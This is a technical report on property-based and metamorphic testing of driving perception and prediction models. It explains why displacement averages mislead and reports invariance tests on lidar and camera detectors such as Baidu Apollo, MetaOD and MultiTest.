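# Property-based testing of learned perception and prediction in autonomous vehicles

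## Learned driving models and tests without a known right answer

Property-based testing checks software against general statements about how it should behave, called properties, instead of a list of correct answers. A tester writes a property that should hold for every input in some range, runs the software on many such inputs, and looks for one that violates the property. In self-driving vehicles, the software being tested is a set of trained models that detect what is around the vehicle and forecast how it will move. If someone repaints a parked van from white to blue, the position that the software reports for the van should stay the same. A tester can check this without measuring where the van stood.

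### From sensor data to a driven path

Most self-driving systems are a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points) collect raw data, and satellite positioning and motion sensors help to locate the vehicle. A perception model turns camera, lidar or radar data into a list of objects and their positions, and related software finds the lanes and reads the traffic lights. A prediction model forecasts the paths of the moving objects on that list over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a route through the road network, a manoeuvre such as following or changing lanes, and the exact speeds and steering angles. Control software turns those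 into commands to the steering and brakes.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb 25 metres ahead. The perception model outputs the label "pedestrian", a position and perhaps a speed. The prediction model then outputs one or more likely paths, each with a probability, such as stopping at the kerb or crossing the road. The planner works from these paths rather than the camera image, and slows the car because one of them enters the car's lane. If the perception model misses the pedestrian, the prediction model has nothing to forecast and the planner plans for a clear road. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this spread of errors from one model to the next as one reason researchers have moved towards other designs.

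An end-to-end model is a single network that maps sensor data directly to control commands or to waypoints, the points that the vehicle should reach at set times. In the purest versions, the object list and forecasts are either absent or represented only as numbers inside the network, so a tester has fewer intermediate outputs to check.

A vision-language-action (VLA) driving model takes camera images, writes a text description or reason, and outputs a driving path. Hu and colleagues write the design as a = H(F(x)). A large vision-language network F condenses the inputs x (images, the vehicle's own speed and steering, sometimes an instruction such as "turn left") into an internal representation, and an action head H converts that into an action a, often a list of waypoints. In some versions, the language network only guides a separate planner, which produces the path.

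Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of VLA driving models, is a current example. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a language network that receives images from several cameras, a record of the vehicle's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short passage linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network then refines random noise, step by step, into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which are converted into a path. According to NVIDIA, the latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and uses up to seven cameras. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has picked Alpamayo for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, with data collection due to start in Madrid in 2027.

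Sensible written reasons from such a model are weak evidence that its path is sensible, so a test has to examine the path itself. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to keep the reasons consistent with the driving, and the prompt in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) asks for the reasoning first and the path second. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons into driving VLAs, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical as long as the model still had either the camera images or the record of its recent motion. In Alpamayo 1.5, the text had no measurable influence in any configuration. Reasons and paths may still agree on ordinary roads, since both derive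 from the same images.

### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is right, such as a pocket calculator for checking a payroll program. For a driving model, the output may be a path or a list of detected objects. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) defines the oracle problem as the situation in which verifying a test result is extremely difficult or impossible, and includes cases where an oracle exists but takes too many resources to use. Both difficulties occur when testing driving models.

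Labelling driving data by hand takes a long time because there is so much of it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which announces an open driving model, puts the curated training data behind Alpamayo 1 at 80,000 hours, likely selected from more than a million hours of driving. At ten frames a second, that is almost three billion frames. Labelling them at one minute each would take a person 48 million hours, and the labels would cover only the situations the cars happened to encounter.

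Developers use models to label data for other models, which helps with the volume but does not supply an oracle. NVIDIA compared the reasons that Alpamayo 2 Super generated as labels with experts' annotations on 8,000 internal clips, and the similarity score was 0.652. The score measures how alike the texts are, so it does not mean that a third of the labels were wrong, but it does mean that the automatic labels cannot simply replace the experts' annotations. The labelling model and the model under test may also share blind spots. If both overlook cyclists at dusk, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

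The right answer can also be ambiguous, and more money does not remove the ambiguity. Two careful people can disagree about where the outline of a half-hidden cyclist ends, or whether a figure on the pavement is waiting to cross. Forecasts are even harder to judge, because a recording contains only the path a pedestrian took and not the others she might as reasonably have taken. Displacement error, the usual score for a prediction model, is the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one, so it compares the prediction with only one of several possible outcomes. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) similarly say of the whole vehicle's behaviour that real traffic is too complex for anyone to list all the expected outcomes.

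### Properties in place of answers

Software testers faced the problem of testing without a known right answer long before it came up in cars, and two lines of work from around 2000 offer a way around it. The first is QuickCheck, a tool for testing Haskell programs (Claessen and Hughes, 2000). The programmer writes a property as a small piece of code, and the tool generates random inputs, 100 by default, and reports any input on which the property fails.

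Their first example is a function that reverses a list. One true property is that reversing two lists joined together gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the opposite order. A programmer can test this without preparing a table of lists and their reversals. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, the property is false, and QuickCheck soon returns a counterexample such as the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Reversing the joined list gives [1, −2, 2], while the mistaken rule gives [2, 1, −2].

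Counterexamples can be large and hard to read. Claessen and Hughes credit an early user, Andy Gill, with the remedy that testers now call shrinking. Once the tool finds a failing input, it tries smaller, similar inputs to see whether they fail too. In driving, a tool could start with a scene of forty road users in which a forecast goes wrong, then remove road users one at a time until only those needed for the failure remain.

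QuickCheck can generate a list at random, but an image of random pixels is just noise and contains no street. Claessen and Hughes warn that random testing means little without attention to which inputs come up. It is more practical to start with a recorded or simulated scene and alter it, and metamorphic testing already provided a method for doing so.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed metamorphic testing in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers usually set aside a test once the program has passed it, and suggested building new tests from the old ones, on the assumption that the program still contains errors. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. For a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route from B to A must be as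 long as the shortest route from A to B. The report lists a short program with one faulty line and shows that testing the reversed trip, together with two partial trips through an intermediate point, reveals the error.

The sine function is a simple example. For every angle x, in radians, sin(π − x) = sin x. Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for x = 1. Without tables or a second program, the tester cannot tell whether that is correct, but she can run the program again on π − 1, about 2.1416. If it returns 0.8392, the two outputs differ by 0.0023, far more than rounding to four decimals explains, so at least one of them is wrong. She has found a fault without knowing the sine of 1, although she does not know which output is wrong.

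She would have learned less if the outputs had agreed. A program that returns 0.5 for every input satisfies the relation, and so does one that returns double the right value. She can catch the first with another relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, and the second by checking that outputs lie between −1 and 1. This bound applies to a single run, so it is a property but not a metamorphic relation, a term Chen and his co-authors reserve for properties that compare the outputs of two or more runs on related inputs.

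Like the constant program, a perception model that reports an empty road whatever the camera records would pass every test in which a tester repaints a van. Testers therefore need several different properties, and how many is partly an empirical question. In a 2018 review, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. Six programs are a small sample, and the figure may not carry over to neural networks with billions of parameters, but the result suggests that a few diverse relations are more useful than many similar ones.

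### The form of a test

A metamorphic test of a driving model has the same parts as the sine test. With the repainted van, it runs as follows.

1. The tester takes a source case, here a recorded camera frame with a white van parked ahead, and runs the perception model on it. The model places the van 24.0 metres away.
2. She applies a transformation, a defined change to the input. In this case she recolours the van blue and leaves everything else alone. The result is the follow-up case.
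3. She runs the same model on the follow-up case, and it places the van 24.3 metres away.
4. She compares the two outputs under the required relation, which is that the van's position should not change, and applies a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as no change. Here it is 0.5 metres.
5. She records a verdict. A shift of 0.3 metres is a pass; had the model moved the van to 27 metres, the test would have found a violation.

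This test passes when d(M(x), M(T(x))) ≤ ε, where M is the model, x the source case, T the transformation, d a measure of distance between outputs and ε the tolerance. The violation rate is the share of source cases in which the property fails. If a property concerns a single output, the tester skips the transformation and checks that output directly.

Strict equality can fail even in plain arithmetic. Claessen and Hughes point out that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c) for a computer's whole numbers, but not for its decimal ones. Alpamayo also generates paths from random noise, so two runs on an identical scene can produce different paths. A tester must either use the same noise for both runs or measure the ordinary spread between runs and set the tolerance to allow for it. Otherwise she will attribute to the blue paint a difference that would have appeared anyway.

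The relation need not be an equality. Four kinds of property cover most of what testers ask of driving models:

- Invariance: when something irrelevant changes, the output should stay the same within the tolerance. Repainting a parked van should not move it.
- Required sensitivity: when something relevant changes, the output must change. If a pedestrian appears in the lane, the list of detected objects must gain a pedestrian.
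- Monotonic: as one input rises and the rest stays fixed, the output may move in only one direction. As the gap to a stopped car shrinks, the planned speed may fall or stay level, but it may not rise.
- Conditional: whenever a stated condition holds, the output must meet a stated requirement. While the traffic light is red, the planned path must end before the stop line.

A single relation can combine these kinds. Liang and colleagues use large language models to turn traffic rules into relations with a fixed wording. One of them reads, in substance: given that the vehicle is approaching an intersection, when the tester adds a red light at the roadside, then the vehicle should slow down. This relation requires the output to change when the light is added, but it applies only when the vehicle is approaching an intersection.

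The identity sin(π − x) = sin x is a theorem, so a program that breaks it by more than rounding error must be faulty. Relations for driving come from traffic rules, physics and common sense, and they can be wrong. A car that is already standing at the intersection cannot slow down when the red light appears, so if a test marks it as a failure, the error is in the property. Claessen and Hughes had a similar experience when they used QuickCheck on a familiar program that matches logical expressions. They found no error in the program, but a property they had thought obvious was false in some cases, and they had to add a condition to it. Even when the property is correct, a violation shows a fault in the model only if the property applies to the altered scene. Liang and colleagues give the example of a motorway scene, which cannot be used to test whether a vehicle slows down in a school zone.

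## Average error and what it hides

Developers usually run a model on thousands of recorded scenes and report its average error, rather than starting from properties. This is open-loop testing, in which a program compares the outputs with the recording and no vehicle acts on them. In closed-loop testing, the outputs drive a simulated or real vehicle. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an open-loop model produces one fixed path from its first observation, while a closed-loop model receives new observations at every step and can react to them.

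### The usual scores

Suppose a model forecasts a cyclist's path over H time steps, and let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the recorded position at step t. The model may output one forecast or K alternatives. The common scores are:

- Average displacement error: ADE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H) / H.
- Final displacement error: FDE = e_H.
- Best-of-K error: minADE = the lowest ADE among the K forecasts, and minFDE = the lowest FDE.
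- Miss rate: (number of cases with minFDE > r) / (number of all cases), where r is a limit, often 2 metres.

If a predicted position is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6 metres after one, two and three seconds, the average displacement error (ADE) is 0.8 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 1.6 metres. Benchmarks then average each metric over all cases.

ADE covers the whole path, so both a wrong speed and a wrong turn raise it. FDE is more useful for judging where the cyclist ends up. minADE suits models that output several possible paths, since the recording contains only one. But minADE ignores every forecast except the best. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian walking along the pavement, with one unlikely forecast in which she crosses the road. The vehicle may brake because of that forecast, even though it has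 no effect on minADE.

Detectors need a different score because they output a list of objects with a confidence for each. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box enough or, on some benchmarks, if the two centres are close enough. Accepting only detections above a high confidence threshold usually gives high precision and low recall, and lowering the threshold adds both real objects and false ones. Average precision is the mean precision over all thresholds, with each weighted by the recall it adds. It reflects both missed objects and false alarms without depending on a single threshold.

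### Rare errors and their direction

Predictor A is wrong by 0.5 metres in each of 1,000 scenes. Predictor B is wrong by 0.4 metres in 990 scenes and by 8 metres in the other ten. B's mean error is (990 × 0.4 + 10 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.476 metres, so B ranks above A on this measure. But an error of 8 metres is more than two lane widths, so B could place a pedestrian who is crossing the road on the pavement.

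Other summaries recover some of what the average hides. With a limit of 2 metres, the miss rate is 0% for A and 1% for B, which reverses the ranking. Squaring the errors before averaging also reverses it, giving 0.25 for A and about 0.80 for B. But the miss rate would be the same whether B's ten large errors were 3 metres or 30 metres. Besides the size of rare errors, an average hides the direction of an error, its relevance to the driving decision, and the reason the model was right. It can also stay the same when a change to the scene improves some forecasts and worsens others.

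An average can hide frequent errors in rare situations. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a simple camera-based planner on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, and added a module that detects the layout of the road. With the module, the share of planned paths that hit another road user fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Because turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have rejected the module.

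ADE and FDE measure the distance between a forecast and the true path, but not the direction of the error. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) simulated a vehicle meeting another road user head-on and compared two wrong forecasts for that road user. Both had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but one veered away from the vehicle's path, and only the other, which veered into it, gave the vehicle a reason to swerve.

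### Errors that change the plan

One remedy is to weight each error by its effect on the vehicle's plan. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a planner on about 1.2 million recorded paths and ran it twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every place the vehicle might be over the next few seconds. Their score, PKL, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when the detector makes no errors.

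To see what PKL responds to, Philion and his co-authors deleted five vehicles at a time from the labelled scenes. The usual nuScenes detection score hardly changed with the choice of vehicles, while PKL was worse when the missing ones were close or fast. They also showed people pairs of faulty detections on which the two scores disagreed and asked which was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the faults were artificial and the comments left the researchers unsure that everyone had understood the task.

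PKL also depends on the planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that the score may change drastically with a different planner and that its size is hard to interpret. Ivanovic and Pavone tried to avoid the dependence on a planner by using a cost function, a formula that assigns lower numbers to better plans, and fitting it to human driving. They then calculated how sharply the cost changes as a road user's forecast position shifts, and used this sensitivity to weight forecast errors. In the head-on example, the sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the vehicle's path, 0.21 for the one that veered away and 0.57 for the road user's actual movement. The weight is 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the actual movement, so the dangerous error is multiplied by 1.33 and the harmless one by 1.

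The same weighting gave mixed results for real models. When Ivanovic and Pavone required more accuracy for objects that mattered to the plan, the average precision of a leading detector fell. Some fall was likely, because stricter matching can never raise that score. The prediction model Trajectron++, however, was most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most.

Later proposals distinguish between types of error. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) splits a perception error into a part that affects the choice of action and a part that does not. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) changes average precision to account for the direction of an error. A detection counts as a miss if it places the near side of an object farther away than it is by more than a set margin. Such errors are dangerous because a driver who overestimates the distance to a stopped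 lorry brakes too late. All of these scores still need labelled objects or recorded paths, and each adds a model or rule that may be wrong.

### Good scores from the vehicle's own speed

A model can also produce the right path for a poor reason. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng et al., 2023) describes a small network trained without camera or lidar input. It received 21 numbers: the vehicle's last four positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. By common practice, the command comes from the recorded future path, so it reveals part of what the network must predict. The network's average displacement error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD, the most accurate camera-based model in the comparison.

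VAD's planned paths hit other road users less often than those of Zhai's network, in 0.14% of samples against 0.19%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check also used grid squares half a metre wide, which were so coarse that it counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions. Zhai and his co-authors call their network an impractical toy and attribute its success to flaws in the benchmark.

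Li and colleagues removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them, and the error was still only 0.35 metres. They attribute this to the fact that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where a vehicle can usually continue as it was. Camera-based models appear to learn the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD a speed reading of half the real value, its error rose from 0.37 to 3.19 metres, but blanking the cameras had little effect. Some change was expected, since a planner should respond to its own speed, but it is worrying that correct images did so little to offset the false reading.

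Li and colleagues exposed part of the problem by also measuring how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. This happened in 2.93% of cases for the network without cameras, compared with 1.59% for UniAD, another camera-based model. The measurement also revealed a fault in a correction step that UniAD applies to its paths to avoid collisions. Switching the step on reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased crossings of the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

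Since then, researchers have changed both the models and the benchmarks. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that setting the speed input to zero raises VAD's error by more than 800%. It proposes a design that processes the scene and the vehicle's own motion separately before combining them. The design's driving scores fell less with false speed readings, including in closed-loop simulation.

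NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, replaces distance from the recorded path with a set of rules. It scores a planned path of four seconds as

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12,

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a smooth ride cannot make up for a crash. These are requirements on the output, much like the properties in this report, although NAVSIM still combines them into one number.

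*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on NAVSIM with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Across seven planners, the correlation between displacement error and closed-loop results was −0.36. The negative sign means that planners with lower error tended to score better, but seven planners are too few to tell a weak relation from none. NAVSIM's collision term alone had a correlation of 0.45 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for its progress term. One reason is that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so a closed-loop score is not a pure measure of safety either. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score of the eight planners but came fifth on Bench2Drive.

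### FluidTest

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) introduced FluidTest, the most direct comparison of displacement error with human judgements of danger. FluidTest uses the 151 scenes left from Waymo's public dataset of rare and difficult driving situations after removing those in which the future was plainly uncertain, the camera data had severe errors, or the human driver held a constant velocity. Dropping the constant-velocity scenes removes the easiest cases for the own-speed shortcut.

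For each scene, annotators saw the planner's path and the human driver's path drawn on the camera images. They marked yes, no or not sure for whether the planner's path added a threat that the human's did not. Language-model agents then matched the threats to 32 types, which the team had derived from California's driver handbook, and human reviewers settled the cases the agents could not. The main score is the share of scenes with no added threat.

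| Planner | ADE over 5 seconds (metres) | Scenes with no added threat | Scenes with no added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 35% | 83% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 47% | 84% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 49% | 91% |

Poutine, a planner built on a vision-language model, had the lowest displacement error but added a threat in 65% of scenes. RAP, a more conventional end-to-end planner, had the highest error and the best safety result. The largest category of threat was poor driving quality, which affected a third of Poutine's scenes, and most threats were not imminent crashes. But Poutine also added collision threats in more scenes than RAP did, about 26 compared with 14.

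Waymo's human-based score, which rates a path by its closeness to paths that people have already graded, did not solve the problem. Of the highest-rated paths, 40% still added a threat. One path that failed to yield to a cyclist received a perfect score because the graded path it resembled had not yielded either.

The comparison covers only three planners, so one ranking would exactly reverse the other by chance one time in six. The gap between Poutine and RAP is about 21 scenes, but RAP leads VMA by only three, and Poutine's displacement error is only two centimetres lower than VMA's. The test used a reimplementation of Poutine because its developers had not released the code, and VMA is the team's own planner.

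The labels also came mainly from people working on the project. On Poutine's paths, three project researchers agreed with one another in 79% of cases, or 0.71 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Sun and colleagues think training would close the gap, but they did not test this.

FluidTest also promotes a new score, and one of its arguments for that score is weak. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP added one, which is presented as a sign that the score finds scenes that are hard for any planner. The comparable overlap for the worst tenth of scenes by displacement error was 56%. But the threat labels cover around half of all scenes, and two large sets overlap more by chance than two small ones. The paper is stronger evidence that displacement error can mislead than that the new score is sound.

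### The case for averages

Displacement error tracks danger to some extent. In FluidTest, larger errors correlated with more added threats among paths from the same planner, and the correlation was stronger for errors measured over five seconds than over three. It was weaker when Sun and colleagues compared different planners. ADE is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions of the same model than between two unrelated designs.

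Results for prediction models are similar. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran predictors with a planner on 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relation between a predictor's average displacement error (ADE) and how well the vehicle drove. They suggest scoring accuracy in simple scenes and the variety of forecasts in critical ones. However, a predictor can easily produce variety by scattering paths across the road, and a planner that plans for all of them may never get through a junction.

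Part of the mismatch between ADE and driving performance arises because other road users in the recordings cannot react to the vehicle. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) measured ADE again in an interactive simulation, where they can. The difference between the two settings accounted for 77.0% of the mismatch with one planner and 70.3% with another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also reports ADE in closed loop, but as a measure of how closely the vehicle behaves like a human driver, because the vehicle's path and the human's develop under different conditions.

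Averages are also quick to compute and repeatable. According to Wang and colleagues, a closed-loop evaluation in the CARLA simulator takes hours for each model, and the same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. An open-loop score takes a small fraction of that time and is almost the same on every run, so a developer can check every new version of a model and compare it with published results.

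The best support for relying on such scores comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which trained a series of prediction models of increasing size and used them to drive in closed loop. As training computation grew, the number of failures fell along a power law, as open-loop error did, and the paper concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. However, the models all shared one basic design, and Wang and colleagues note that the relation does not hold between designs.

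## Changes that should not affect what the car detects

An invariance test compares a model's outputs on a scene with its outputs on an altered version of that scene, rather than with labels, as an average score does. Most such tests of perception models add or remove something in a scene, then check whether the model still detects everything else.

### Invariance for a list of objects

The repainted van was one source case with one change. An invariance property covers a whole range of both. Let X be the set of inputs, such as lidar frames recorded on dry roads, and let 𝒯 be the set of allowed changes. A model M is invariant on X under 𝒯, within a tolerance ε, if

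d(M(x), M(T(x))) ≤ ε for every x in X and every T in 𝒯.

One violation disproves the property. Passing tests cannot prove it, because nobody can try every frame with every change.

Choosing 𝒯 takes care, since a change can alter more than the tester intends. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland rotated the simulated surroundings of a drone and expected it to fly as before, but in some orientations it had trouble landing. They had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow now fell across the landing pad. The test had found a real weakness in the drone's vision in shadow, but one largely unrelated to rotation.

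The distance d also needs a definition, because a perception model returns a list of objects rather than a number. The tester has to decide which box in the second list corresponds to which box in the first. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Seen from above, a car might fill a box 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If the second run moves the box half a metre forwards, the IoU is 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.80, but moving it half a metre sideways gives 1.3 / 2.3, or about 0.57. With the common minimum IoU of 0.5, the box can move 1.5 metres lengthways before the match fails, but only 0.6 metres sideways. A tester who cares about the gap to the car in front therefore also needs a limit, in metres, on how far the box can move.

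Let O be the set of objects found in the source case and O′ the set found in the follow-up case. After matching the boxes, the tester can require one of three relations:

- Equality, O′ = O: the model finds the same objects both times.
- Inclusion, O ⊆ O′: the model still finds every object it found before, and may find others.
- Reverse inclusion, O′ ⊆ O: the model finds nothing new, and may lose some objects.

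Inclusion suits a tester mainly worried about missed obstacles. *SETA* (2026), which traces faults in systems built from several models, uses reverse inclusion for a detector on railway vehicles. The detections in the altered image must be a subset of the original ones, and each remaining box must keep its label and overlap its original with an IoU above 0.9. A detector that reported nothing on altered images would meet all three conditions, while one that reported obstacles everywhere after the change would pass plain inclusion. Requiring both inclusions is the same as requiring equality.

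### Stray lidar points in Baidu's Apollo

In 2018 Zhou and Sun used an inclusion relation to test the part of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, that finds obstacles in lidar data, and they published the results in 2019. The software first used a detailed map to identify the region of interest, meaning the drivable road and junctions, and discarded lidar points outside it, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then grouped the remaining points into obstacles, and another step drew a box around each one.

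If the filter discards points outside the region, adding a few points there should not change what the software detects. In Zhou and Sun's example, an insect 100 metres away should not stop the software from detecting a pedestrian in front of the vehicle.

1. They drew 1,000 frames at random from a recording that Baidu's engineers had made in September 2017, and ran the detector on each to obtain O.
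2. They scattered n extra points at random outside the region of interest, at heights within the range already present in the frame.
3. They ran the detector on the altered frame to obtain O′.
4. They recorded a violation if O′ contained fewer obstacles than O.

They did this for three values of n, which made 6,000 runs in all.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles, out of 1,000 | Violation rate |
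|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

A normal frame held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1%. In one frame the system stopped detecting a pedestrian after ten points were added, and in another it stopped detecting three cars after 1,000 were added. Ordinary variation between runs would not explain why the rate rose so sharply with the number of points. The property is hard to dispute because it follows from Baidu's own description of the filter. The test does not show where the fault lay. If the filter had removed every added point, the network would have received the same input both times, so the points must have had some effect that the filter did not remove.

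Step 4 is a weaker check than inclusion because it compares only the number of objects. If the detector finds a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian in the source frame, then a car, a cyclist and a non-existent obstacle in the altered one, the test passes even though the detector has lost the pedestrian. A drop in the count always violates inclusion, so the share of frames that violated inclusion was at least as high as the table shows.

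The rates may still overstate the danger on the road. Zhou and Sun did not test two further stages of Apollo: a tracker that follows each obstacle from frame to frame, and a step that makes the obstacle's type more consistent over time. A tracker can keep following an obstacle through a frame in which the detector misses it. Zhou and Sun describe 2.7% as the probability that ten stray points make the car miss an obstacle, but they measured only the detector's output on single frames.

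Baidu's team confirmed the problem in March 2018, nine days after receiving the report, and suggested further training on altered data. The figures are for software from that period and don't show how Apollo performs now.

Later lidar tests went beyond stray points. *LiRTest* (Guo, Feng and Chen, 2022) used metamorphic relations to find failures in models that draw three-dimensional boxes around objects, and *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems* (Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum, 2023) altered recordings to test models that assign a type to each lidar point. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) describes the effect of altered lidar data on the rest of the driving system as underexplored.

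### Objects added to camera images

Some tests add an ordinary part of traffic, such as a car, rather than a nearly meaningless stray lidar point. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) introduced MetaOD, a tool that cuts objects out of some photographs and pastes them into others. If O and O′ are the sets of objects detected before and after object o is pasted in, the relation is O′ \ {o} = O, where the backslash means "without". The detector should find the same objects as before, whether or not it finds the new one. The test ignores the new object as a precaution, because a pasted object may look unnatural and a detector could reasonably miss it.

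MetaOD takes several steps to keep the image plausible. It discards the smallest 90% of the cut-out objects, which are often blurred or incomplete. To add a bird to a photograph of birds, it picks the one whose pixels most resemble the birds already there and resizes it to their average size. It never pastes an object over another, so the original objects remain as visible as before. However, it has no information about depth and can paste a car in mid-air.

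To compare the two runs, MetaOD treats the original detections as labels and requires an average precision of 100%. This is looser than requiring identical detections, so it allows small shifts in the boxes, but it can also miss phantoms that the detector reports with low confidence. For example, if the detector finds three original objects with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a phantom with 0.6, the phantom adds no recall, so the average precision stays at 100%.

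Wang and Su tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public models. They used 500 background photographs from COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes. MetaOD created 292,206 images, and 38,345 of them (13.1%) caused a failure. Failure rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after MetaOD added a vehicle.

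MetaOD searches for failures, so the 13.1% is not the rate at which a new object would cause trouble in ordinary photographs. In a pilot with 14,850 insertions, placing the object at random caused a failure in 9.8% of images, and placing it close to an existing object caused one in 17.0%. MetaOD uses the second method, and whenever it finds a failure, it moves the pasted object towards the centre of the other objects to look for more.

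The published totals match a count of 282,820 images, ten insertions for each detected object, plus 9,386 images from this second search, all of which were failures. Without the second search, 28,959 of 282,820 images failed, or 10.2%. That is still a high rate for insertions that cover no other object, but the detectors were general-purpose models from 2019 and the images were mostly ordinary photographs, so the rate is weak evidence about current driving models.

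### Cameras and lidar together

Many vehicles combine camera and lidar data, which makes it harder to insert an object correctly. If a tester adds a car to the image but not to the point cloud, the data from the two sensors conflict, and that conflict may cause a failure. *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents MultiTest, a tool that adds the same three-dimensional car model to both the image and the point cloud.

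MultiTest first finds the road surface in the lidar data and picks a position and heading there for the new car, rejecting any place where the car would collide with something. It creates the car's lidar points by tracing simulated laser beams from the sensor to the car's surface, dropping a few at random and adding a little measurement noise. It renders the car for the camera from the same position and adjusts its colours to the scene. It then removes the lidar points and pixels that the new car would hide, along with any parts of the new car hidden by nearer objects.

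To check that the sensors agreed, Gao and colleagues projected each inserted car's lidar box onto the image and compared it with the car's box there. The mean IoU was 0.82, compared with 0.01 when they combined MetaOD with TauLiM, a separate tool that inserts objects in lidar data. Sixteen people with degrees in computing ranked MultiTest's scenes as more natural than those of three simpler methods. Rendered cars still differ from real ones. *Point Cloud Recombination* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2025) instead augments real lidar recordings with the help of robotic targets.

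MultiTest's relation is O′ = O ∪ {o}, so the model must find both the original objects and the new car. Finding the new car tests required sensitivity rather than invariance, and MultiTest's error counts combine failures of both kinds. Gao and colleagues tested car detection in three models that combine camera and lidar data (CLOCs, EPNet and FConv), one that uses only lidar (SECOND) and one that uses only a camera (Cascade R-CNN). The source cases were 200 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset.

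The tool adds up to three cars to each scene, keeping a car only if it raises an error score based on missed objects, phantom objects and badly placed boxes. Average precision for three-dimensional boxes fell by about 23 points from the original scenes with this search, and by about 9 with random placement. The 9-point drop is the better guide to the effect of adding a few cars, and it is still large for models that scored around 89 or 90 on the standard KITTI benchmark.

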